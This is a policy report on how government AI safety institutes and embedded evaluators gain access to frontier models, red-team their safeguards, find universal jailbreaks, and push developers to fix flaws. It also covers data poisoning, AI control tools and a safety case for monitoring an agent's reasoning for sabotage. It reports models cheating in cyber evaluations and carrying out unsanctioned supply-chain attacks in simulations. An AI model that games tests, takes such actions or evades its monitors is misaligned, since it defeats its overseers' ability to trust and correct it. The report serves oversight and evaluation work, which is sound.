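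Whether the safeguards are on is separate from the depth of access. A tester with only black-box access can still question a model whose refusal training and filters the developer has removed. To learn both how dangerous the model is and how well the developer has protected it, an institute should ask for two versions, one without safeguards and one as customers will get it. The version without safeguards takes engineering time to produce, and both sides must then guard a more dangerous model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to give outside evaluators versions without safeguards where appropriate.

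In 2025, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes, model variants with some safeguards removed, internal policy frameworks and access to the step-by-step reasoning of monitoring models, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The two organisations met weekly. AISI had much more access than a customer gets, although nothing in the article suggests that it received the weights or the training data.

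Documents can reveal problems that no test of the model would. When METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research, it received five passages redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey on use of the model had a small sample and poorly framed questions. Such a review takes up the developer's staff time. The more an institute learns about one company's methods, the more that company will worry that the institute's testers will reveal them when they visit a rival.

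### Protecting secrets: a model without safeguards

The RUSI paper's Access–Risk Matrix, published in May 2026, offers a way to think about these worries. It rates how much each of eight kinds of access, from asking the model questions to using the computers it runs on, would contribute to seven security risks and to "weaponisation", the use of the model to cause real harm. The rating is "high" if the access would be a primary means of the attack, which would be much harder without it, "medium" if the access helps noticeably, and "low" if it contributes only a little or indirectly.

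Suppose AISI wants to know how much an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, and asks for a copy without safeguards. The matrix has no row for this request because the developer could meet it in several ways. The developer could remove the safeguards itself and let AISI question the model on the company's servers, let AISI read the weights, or let AISI change the weights to remove the refusal training. The ratings for these three kinds of access differ sharply.

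| Risk | Questioning the model | Reading the weights | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Tampering with the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Getting round safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
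| Stolen passwords or keys | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after it should end | Medium | Not applicable | High |

AISI should therefore ask to query a version of the model that the developer has prepared and hosts. This would answer most of AISI's question about biological weapons while the developer kept the weights. Theft would still be a medium risk, because someone could record a very large number of answers and train an imitation of the model on them.

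The ratings in the first column need adjusting because they apply to ordinary models. If the safeguards are already gone, the "high" rating for getting round them matters less. Weaponisation and stolen passwords matter more, because anyone who got hold of a tester's login could get dangerous instructions from the model. Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and expect users to revise them for each case.

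Their list of controls suggests what the agreement should contain. Testers would log in with hardware security keys, their access would expire automatically, and both sides would check at the end that every account was closed. The developer would vet the testers, and the institute would promise not to collect the model's answers to train a copy of it. Testers would have to report any dangerous capability to the developer within a set number of hours. The developer would agree not to sue them for research done in good faith.

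Some of these controls create risks for the institute. A developer that logs every session can read the test questions and could train its next model to do well on them. Some questions may also draw on secret knowledge about weapons. Testing in a classified environment, which the CAISI agreements support, would protect the government's information. But if the developer has to install the model there, a copy of the weights leaves the developer's servers, which makes the request more like those in the second column of the table.

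The matrix has limits as a negotiating tool. Google supported the project, and the ratings come largely from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI developers. The paper considers private evaluators and excludes government regulators, so a non-regulatory institute such as AISI can use the method but not every rating. The matrix also covers only what access puts at risk, not what the tester would learn, so a developer could use it to justify refusing every request with a "high" in its row. The paper itself argues against using security to justify blanket restrictions.

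### Who may publish, and who must answer

The prospect of publication gives an institute leverage, but the developer may fear that publishing a finding will reveal a trade secret or show criminals how to carry out an attack. The same fact can be both commercially sensitive and necessary for judging a risk. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with past negotiations who described this as a key sticking point.

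Private evaluators have found a workable compromise. According to METR, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could approve which non-public evidence appeared in its first Frontier Risk Report, but they had no editorial control. Each company also received a private report. This let developers protect their secrets without letting them tone down METR's conclusions. A state institute could ask for the same terms, plus the right to say publicly when a redaction has weakened its evidence. That right would probably make developers more cautious about sharing secrets. The institute may also have its own reasons to withhold information, such as a flaw that criminals could exploit before the developer fixes it.

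A duty to answer would require the developer to reply to each serious finding by a fixed date, either describing the fix or explaining why it won't make one. This asks for less than a right to block a release, because the developer still decides what to do, and it would give the institute a record of which advice companies reject. Developers may resist for legal reasons. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control. A company facing such a suit may not want a written record of why it left a flaw unfixed.

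METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 resembles such an exchange. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of the report and then a second document it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the second document, and promised to update its review if the public text contained other changes that affected its opinion. Anthropic had no published duty to revise anything, but METR's promise meant that readers would learn if the final text departed from what METR had approved.

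### Where access stops, and the embedded evaluators

AISI's Jade Leung told The Telegraph in April 2026 that no outside power knows what rules AI models are built to follow. Outsiders did know something, because OpenAI had already shown AISI some of its internal policies. But a policy only describes what a company wants its model to do. A tester would need to see the training itself to learn which behaviour it rewarded, and developers have kept the training from AISI.

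On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same that month. By early December Anthropic had one such team in place, and OpenAI had signed narrower agreements.

At Anthropic, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported on 15 October. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak the architecture, but says it will generally try to share it, with internal approval, when the stakes justify doing so. Even METR colleagues who work with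 Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Reuters reported that Anthropic had earlier sought much more control over publication but conceded during the talks. The other partnerships are weaker. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish.

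Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also to evaluate Anthropic's models, but Accenture's business ties to Anthropic pose a different problem. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should embed in a company with which they have other significant business.

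On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and intermediate versions of models. Apollo is to place six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developer. According to *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, an article on the small Russian site The Geek, the pilot had no known start date on the day of the announcement.

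These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

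Apollo's publication terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are better than its access. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. An institute could easily copy that last term, which would let it disclose a developer's refusal to confirm information without revealing the information itself.

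METR's access at Anthropic appears to go further than any that AISI or CAISI has described in public, so an institute can cite it as a precedent when a developer says such access is impossible. The institute would still need staff who can spend months inside one company, and it would have to keep them from passing one developer's secrets to another.

The developer's employees also have to feel safe talking to outsiders. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If an institute relies on such conversations, its agreement with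 the developer should name the staff who may talk to it, set out what they may share, and protect them from punishment for doing so.

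## Getting a flaw fixed before release

Once an institute and a developer have agreed terms, the institute tests the model and reports its findings privately to the developer. The developer makes changes, and the institute tests again. This cycle may repeat many times before the developer decides whether to release the model. One or both sides then publish an account of the work. The cycle often continues after release.

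### The cycle, step by step

Thorough testing can take longer than a launch schedule allows. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a pilot scheme with three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, testers spend another week or two on manual work, such as developing new attacks. The deepest tier uses full teams of expert attackers, sometimes with trials on human participants, and can last several weeks. All three tiers in turn would take five weeks or more, while the American government preview lasts 30 days at most.

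AISI saves time by designing its tests and drafting its report before the model arrives. It also considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model that resembles the one the developer will release. But it said how to define that resemblance was an open scientific question.

A model can also change after its release. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026 and updated two of them in August, keeping the same safeguards, according to its notes on the update. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists an update to a later model, GPT-6 Luna, dated 29 October. A test done before such an update is weaker evidence about the model customers now use, even if the filters around it are identical.

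After the test, the testers report privately to the developer, which can act on the report only if its engineers can reproduce the problem. A report that the biology filter "seems weak" is too vague to help them. They need to know what the testers typed, how the model responded, which version and settings the testers used, and how often the attack worked. Testers have reasons to withhold some of these details. AISI wants to give developers enough information for an effective fix without revealing its full testing method, and it was still working out how to share findings that bear on national security.

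The developer must then choose between blocking one attack and removing the weakness that made it possible. A narrow patch is quicker, but a slight variation on the attack may get past it. A good retest therefore includes variations as well as the original attack, and is run on the version that customers will get. In November 2026 UK AISI published a case study of how the choice of attacks can make tests of a monitoring system misleading.

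The developer decides whether to release a model. At OpenAI, staff write an internal report on the safeguards, and a Safety Advisory Group uses it to make a recommendation to the company. An institute can describe the flaws that remain but can't declare that a model has passed, because AISI considers the science too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe. If an institute finds a flaw just before the launch, the developer has to weigh an uncertain risk against the known downsides of a delay.

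The public record is usually a system card, in which the developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. The public therefore often reads the developer's summary of an institute's findings. The institutes have sometimes published their own findings. After jointly testing OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, they released an overview and a technical report, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

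### The joint work of 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with AISI and CAISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Under certain circumstances, they could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

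CAISI's testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections stood in the way. They then got round those protections by combining the flaws with a weakness in the AI itself. Their demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. If CAISI had reported the flaws while it still thought them harmless, OpenAI might reasonably have given them a low priority.

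OpenAI does not mention a retest of this fix in its account. CAISI also attacked the product after OpenAI had released it, so the case is not quite an example of a repair before release.

AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards lasted longer, starting in May 2025 and continuing through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Besides the prototypes and internal policies described earlier, OpenAI gave AISI custom configurations based on its previous results. It switched off some defences so testers could examine others separately, and disabled the system that bans abusive accounts. AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that get round a model's safeguards across many kinds of forbidden request.

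OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering the moderation system, and OpenAI changed the product's settings to fix them. Other reports led it to correct how its systems enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. OpenAI doesn't say how long each flaw took to fix, but it describes repeated rounds in which AISI attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI retested them with new attacks.

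According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off a large number of warnings. A real attacker would therefore probably attract attention and eventually lose the account. But AISI could still bypass the safeguards, and the tests didn't show whether a ban would have stopped it, because OpenAI had disabled the banning system for them.

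Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its Claude models. The institutes tested the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic supplied versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so the testers could develop an attack on an easy target and refine it against harder ones. They could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked.

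Most of the weaknesses the testers found involved harmful requests disguised in ways the classifiers failed to recognise. Anthropic patched one group of flaws and improved its detection methods for others. It restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because it judged that a patch would leave the underlying weakness in place. The testers also built an automated system for improving attacks, which produced another universal jailbreak. Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to improve its defences when it published its account.

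Anthropic does not say how long repairs took or whether the institutes confirmed any particular fix. The testers did have a chance to notice a failed repair, because Anthropic kept giving them its latest systems and the two sides were in daily contact at critical periods. Some of the flaws were found only after the models' release.

The institutes' announcements add little to these accounts. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that the institute had received in-depth access and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. NIST credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" and referred to the same two posts. Both governments have endorsed the results, but the detailed evidence comes from the companies whose products benefited.

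### Fixes in the system cards of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI described AISI's tests of its cyber safeguards in system cards, usually in a single paragraph. In its April card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including longer tasks in which the model acted as an agent.

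OpenAI made several updates to the safeguards in response. AISI could not verify that the final arrangement worked because the version it received had a configuration problem, and OpenAI released the model without AISI's confirmation. The Decoder also reported that AISI could not verify the safeguards. The card does not state how long AISI had access or how long the updates took, and it reports no later retest.

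Other outside testers had also attacked the cyber safeguards, and OpenAI states in the same card that the launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks verified in those campaigns. That claim does not cover AISI's jailbreak.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, describes several rounds of testing and repair. AISI could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' decisions in real time. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours, and these appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

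OpenAI makes stronger claims about other testers' findings in the same document. Four private organisations began testing on 3 June, about five weeks before the card came out, and OpenAI says that before launch it mitigated everything they found. It also reports that the best attack from its own automated search initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after further work on the safeguards. OpenAI gives no such figures for AISI's jailbreaks and does not say that AISI confirmed the fixes. AISI probably checked some earlier fixes as the rounds went on, but each time it found another way through.

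OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and included AISI's warning in the system card. The company argued that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model, and that an attacker must complete a series of steps, while the safeguards may block any one of them. It aimed to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" on finding a jailbreak. AISI often needed only hours to find one, although it had inside information that a criminal would lack.

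### Repairs, delays and retraining

In all these cases the developer mainly responded by repairing a safeguard, and there is far more public evidence for repairs than for any other result. Repairs are the easiest change for a developer to accept, because engineers can update filters and monitors without retraining the model or moving the release date.

There is much less evidence that an institute's findings have delayed or narrowed a release. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) claims that AISI's work helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but gives no example. OpenAI did narrow the releases of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 by reserving some of their most sensitive cyber abilities for vetted users, but it attributed this to the models' growing capabilities and its own analysis of the threats. AISI may have influenced the decision in private, but the models'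 system cards do not credit it.

In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing stronger controls for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. It said it would work alongside governments and safety institutes so that models like Astra reached users responsibly. This promise to cooperate is not evidence that an institute's finding changed the release.

Developers also change how they train the model itself. They have published results of these changes but little about the institutes' part in them. Astra withstands jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 partly because of new training techniques, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. OpenAI also tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Those may well include some of AISI's, but the overview does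 not mention the institute.

New training does not always improve safety. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training data on biology where earlier models had distinguished poorly between dangerous and harmless requests. On its test of the most severe requests, the share of safe responses fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for Sol, while the share of harmless biology requests that the model answered without needless refusal rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. A model that refuses less can be more useful but slightly less safe, and an institute that tests only for jailbreaks could miss one side of this tradeoff.

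Some findings concern what a model does on its own initiative, which a better filter on users' requests would not fix. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after Astra's release, UK AISI published an evaluation of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. In simulations, Astra carried out these attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models. A developer can monitor a model's actions more closely, but would probably have to train the model differently to change the behaviour. That takes longer than a patch, and the result may reach the public only in a later model.

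Improvements between models are hard to trace to government testing. In AISI's cyber evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. The card's account of these tests doesn't name any training change that might explain the drop, so it can't be credited to AISI's earlier work.

### From minutes to hours

The best-known evidence that safeguards are improving comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI compared two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards using an attack that was already public. Breaking the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both attacks were universal jailbreaks for biological misuse, and AISI estimated that the second took about 40 times as much effort.

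The UK government publicised this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, which makes a comparison of two systems sound like a general trend. AISI does not state that the same company made both, and biological misuse is one of the areas developers defend most heavily. AISI also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

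In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Davies (2025) acknowledged that time is a crude measure of security. He gave further figures, which differed widely between developers and between kinds of request. The table lists them alongside those for the two systems in AISI's report and the later results from OpenAI's system cards.

| Published | System | Kind of misuse | Expert time needed |
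|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Earlier unnamed system | Biological | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Later unnamed system | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| December 2025 | One unnamed model | Biological | About 5 hours |
| December 2025 | The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Recent models from different developers | Same type of request | About 30 minutes to about 5 hours |
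| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often within hours |

The 2026 figures show that the best-resourced developers were still releasing models whose safeguards AISI could defeat within a working day. OpenAI's overview of Astra gives no comparable time. The figures neither extend nor refute the earlier trend, because they concern hacking and the testers' access may have differed between tests.

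The attackers' methods have improved as well. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program does the searching, the hours an expert spends breaking a system are a poorer measure of its security. Davies had said that his team became more sophisticated each time the defenders made progress. A system that still takes seven hours to break may have become much stronger, because the testers have also improved.

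Making jailbreaks harder to find makes misuse less likely. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to find one, and a long search gives the developer more chances to notice and ban the attacker. But once someone finds a universal jailbreak and shares it, other people can use it with little effort until the developer fixes it. Fixing shared jailbreaks quickly after release may therefore protect the public more than work before release that makes them take a few hours longer to find.

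AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and companies time to prepare. It does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, partly because other developers can later build equally capable systems more cheaply and may protect them less well.

### How much of the gain is due to AISI

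AISI concludes that a model's resistance to attack depends mostly on how much effort and money the company puts into its defences. Its data give little support to another possible explanation for the improvement, that cleverer models are better at recognising an attack. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, scores on a standard test of ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in models' resistance (R² = 0.097).

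AISI is one of many contributors to that effort. The *Trends Report* attributes the progress to new safety training, extra monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and more work on finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of other testing on the biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. For GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 graphics-processor hours on automated searches for jailbreaks. Anthropic receives many reports through its public bug bounty programmes.

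The strongest public evidence for the institutes' influence is Anthropic's statement that a jailbreak reported by government testers prompted it to restructure its safeguards. Few other public claims about the institutes link a particular finding so directly to a particular change, and this change went beyond blocking the reported attack. However, Anthropic has an interest in praising its partners, and it might have found the same weakness later by itself.

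An outsider could start measuring AISI's contribution by comparing its findings with the developer's. For example, if AISI found 12 flaws and the developer's testers, working separately, found 20, with 6 flaws on both lists, AISI would have found 6 that the developer missed. The developer's testers would have caught half of the flaws on AISI's list, which suggests that they catch about half of all flaws. Their 20 findings would then imply a total of about 40. The two teams would have found 26 different flaws between them, so about 14 would remain.

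If the developer had instead already listed 11 of the 12 flaws AISI found, AISI would have added only one. The estimated total would be about 22, and the two teams would have found 21 of them. AISI would report 12 genuine flaws in either case, so it is hard to judge an institute's contribution from the number of flaws it reports unless the developer also discloses how many it already knew about.

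Biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the size of animal populations, but it depends on two assumptions that hold poorly in AI testing. The first is that the teams search independently, but Anthropic gave government testers a list of known vulnerabilities, which they would avoid reporting again. The second is that every flaw is equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to miss the subtlest ones. For a fair comparison, a developer would have to record its own findings before sharing them, and even then the estimate of remaining flaws would probably be too low.

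A before-and-after test would give better evidence. A new team could attack the safeguards as they were before AISI's work and a second version that differed only in the fixes for AISI's reports, with the same access and time for each. If the second version took much longer to break, the improvement would be due to AISI's findings. Comparing the old safeguards with the developer's latest ones would also count every improvement the developer had made for other reasons.

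Comparing developers that work with AISI against those that don't would be easier but less convincing. A company that invites government testers probably already spends more on safety, so its models might be harder to break even without AISI's help. Comparing kinds of misuse within one company has a similar problem, because developers and AISI both concentrate on the most serious risks.

None of these methods requires publishing a working attack. A developer could release the number of flaws, the dates of the reports and repairs, and the success rate before and after each fix, as OpenAI did for its own automated attack on GPT-5.6. Even without such figures, the institutes can fairly claim that they helped make some safeguards harder to break. But they can't take credit for the 40-fold difference, because the public does not know which systems AISI compared or what it had told their developers.

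### Judging a claim that a government institute tested a model

Developers often mention government testing without describing it, as Anthropic does on its page of voluntary commitments. A reader learns from such a mention that some testing took place, but nothing about the results. These questions help to establish how much such a statement is worth:

- Which version did the institute test, and has the developer changed the model or its safeguards since then?
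- How long did the testers have, and did they get the model both with and without its safeguards?
- Which risks did they examine? A good result on biological misuse is little evidence about hacking.
- What did they find? A developer can truthfully announce that an institute tested its model even if the tests went badly.
- What did the developer change, and does it claim to have fixed the flaw or only to have worked on it?
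- Did the institute retest the version that customers received, using variations on the original attack?
- Has the institute published its own account, or does all the information come from the developer?

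## Influencing how the next models are built

A developer that gives an institute a finished model has already chosen the training data and decided which behaviour to reward and whether the model reasons in text that people can read. The institute may still persuade the developer to repair a filter, but few of those decisions will change before release. To influence such decisions, the institute has to reach the developer's researchers while they are planning the next model.

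According to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, the institute tries to influence how developers build future models by acting as an "independent technical partner" that shares its findings with them and recommends remedies. It also turns research into standards and protocols, and tries to persuade developers and other governments to follow them. Developers can welcome this work without changing the models they build.

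### Research with developers

AISI intends some of its research to be used directly in training. For its work on crime, AISI and other government bodies wrote requests for help with offences such as embezzlement, reworded them to make a large set, and gave them to various models. Another model graded each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. If a model gives many substantial answers, this suggests a gap in its refusal training, which AISI reports to the developer. AISI also researches ways to reduce cyber risks, for example by sorting hacking questions into harmful and harmless ones to help developers decide what their models should refuse.

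This takes a developer little work, since it can add the missing examples to its next round of training. But if the developer trains the model on AISI's questions, the model's score can improve while it stays just as likely to help a criminal who spreads a request over several messages. AISI acknowledges that its tests so far have used single written questions.

Formal agreements cover broader research. In December 2025 AISI expanded its collaboration with Google DeepMind through a research memorandum of understanding. Such memorandums normally record what the parties intend to do without making it enforceable. In May 2026 AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on evaluating high-risk capabilities, testing safeguards and making society more resilient. Joint research usually needs the developer's staff and models or data that outsiders cannot access, while the institute contributes specialists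 and links to the rest of government.

In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, jointly reported that data poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. In this kind of attack, an attacker plants material that a developer will later collect and train on. A developer can act on the finding most easily while it is still choosing and checking its data.

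A year later AISI assessed another decision developers make before training, whether to filter dangerous biological material out of the data. In open-weight protein models, it found that the filtering was effective and selective but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can train it further, so a developer that publishes them can't rely on filtering alone.

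A developer can put its name to a study like these without changing how it chooses its training data. To make that harder, a research agreement could name the decision the results are meant to inform and require the developer to report what it decided.

### Inspect and other shared tools

AISI also publishes its testing tools for others to use. In April 2024 it released the code of Inspect, its framework for evaluating language models, which handles common parts of a test such as long conversations, the use of software tools and grading by another model. It added dozens of ready-made evaluations that November. In October 2025 it released ControlArena, a library for experiments on AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its operators. An Engineering Playbook followed in June 2026, with more of the software behind AISI's own testing. AISI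 suggests other organisations could base their own evaluation platforms on its five layers.

With these tools, a developer can run a government institute's tests without giving outsiders access to its models. It can also test intermediate versions of a model, while the training is still fairly easy to change. For example, AISI's RepliBench measures abilities that a model would need to copy itself without human help. Engineers who ran it every week during training might notice a worrying trend months before an outside tester saw the model.

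A developer that runs an institute's test chooses the pass mark and the settings. AISI found that standard evaluations limit how much computing power an AI agent can use, and that raising the limit changes the agent's measured capability. A developer could run AISI's test with a tight limit, truthfully report a low score and carry on with its plans. An institute that wants comparable results needs to publish recommended settings with each test and ask for scores at several limits.

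### Funding alignment research

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. AISI's Alignment Project announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, when new partners brought its total funding to £27 million. If all the money went to those projects, the average grant would be £450,000, which could support a small research team but would not pay to train a frontier model.

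An institute that awards grants needs nothing from developers at first, so it can support methods that no company wants to pursue. But most grant-holders will have to work on smaller models, and only a developer can find out whether a method works on its next frontier model. The developer may decide not to try because the method slows training, makes the model less useful or isn't a priority. A company can praise or even join the programme without using any of its results.

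By early December 2026 the first grant-holders had held their grants for less than ten months, which is very little time for a new method to reach a commercial model. The sums granted and the number of projects are poor measures of influence. A developer's account of how it changed its training to use a grant-holder's method would be much better evidence. An institute could make such an account more likely by getting a developer to agree in advance to try the most promising methods on a frontier model and publish the results, including the failures.

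### Safety cases

A safety case requires a developer to give a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. The practice spread after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question whether following fixed design rules made companies think hard enough about safety.

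*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define what "safe enough" means, the arguments explain why the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope states the conditions under which they hold. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and then the decision-maker, who could be the company's board or a regulator, reads it. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the developer shows otherwise.

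In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They argue that the model in the sketch, which anyone with a free account can use, isn't capable enough to cause such harm. The developer would have to write a new case once the model had improved beyond a safety margin, which allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training.

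Developers already publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies. A framework might set a level of ability below which a model needs no extra protection. A safety case applies to one system, and in it the developer must also explain why that level is the right one.

As models become more capable, developers will no longer be able to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm. They will have to argue instead that their controls prevent harm, that the model can be trusted, or that other AI systems have verified that it is safe. In 2024 there were no well-established methods for supporting any of these arguments. Buhl and colleagues advise developers to sketch the safety case while planning a training run and use it to choose safeguards such as data filtering. If nobody can say what evidence would show that the planned model is safe, the developer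 learns this before paying for the training.

Buhl and colleagues advised governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and to consider using them to enforce rules later. There was no agreed method for writing a case about a frontier model, or agreed standard for how strong one had to be. Regulators also needed people who could review the cases, because approval gives false assurance if reviewers miss a developer's errors or its bias towards its own conclusions. Early cases would help developers and regulators learn. As an interim step, Buhl and colleagues suggested that a government could require developers to submit cases without giving the regulator power to penalise developers or restrict a release.

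There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in older industries, although practitioners mostly think they do. This is another reason to try them before writing them into law. AISI has done some of the groundwork. In November 2024 it published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber abilities, and in May 2025 it published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse.

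Developers have begun to use safety cases. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that its AI was incapable of scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should come before frontier training runs, while they can still affect a model's design. But if a company writes, reviews and judges its own safety case, it could write the case to justify a training run it has already scheduled.

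*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) questioned Google DeepMind's assumption that AI systems working inside the company would face oversight at least as strong as human employees do. The reviewers objected that the company described this oversight only abstractly and had not shown that it worked. Staff might relax the checks to save time, and the people checking the AI's work probably couldn't keep up with how much it produced. The AI might also help write the monitoring software that would later oversee it.

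### An invented safety case

Suppose a developer wants to train a new coding agent for its own staff, and a monitoring program will read the agent's reasoning and block any sabotage. The table gives a very short safety case for this invented agent and the questions an institute might ask.

| Part | What the developer writes | What the institute asks |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Fewer than one act of sabotage a year will get past the monitor | Why is that low enough? |
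| Scope | The agent works only on internal code and reasons in readable text | Could the planned training change how it reasons? |
| Argument | The agent's reasoning reveals sabotage before it happens | Could the agent sabotage code without mentioning it? |
| Evidence | The monitor caught all 200 attempts that testers planted with the current agent | Do planted attempts resemble real ones? |

The perfect score is weaker evidence than the objective requires. When a test produces no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 200 trials that is 1.5%, so if the agent attempted sabotage 1,000 times a year, about 15 attempts could get through. To show that the monitor meets the objective at 1,000 attempts a year, the developer would need it to catch more than 3,000 planted attempts without missing one. The developer could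 instead look for evidence that the agent would attempt sabotage much less often.

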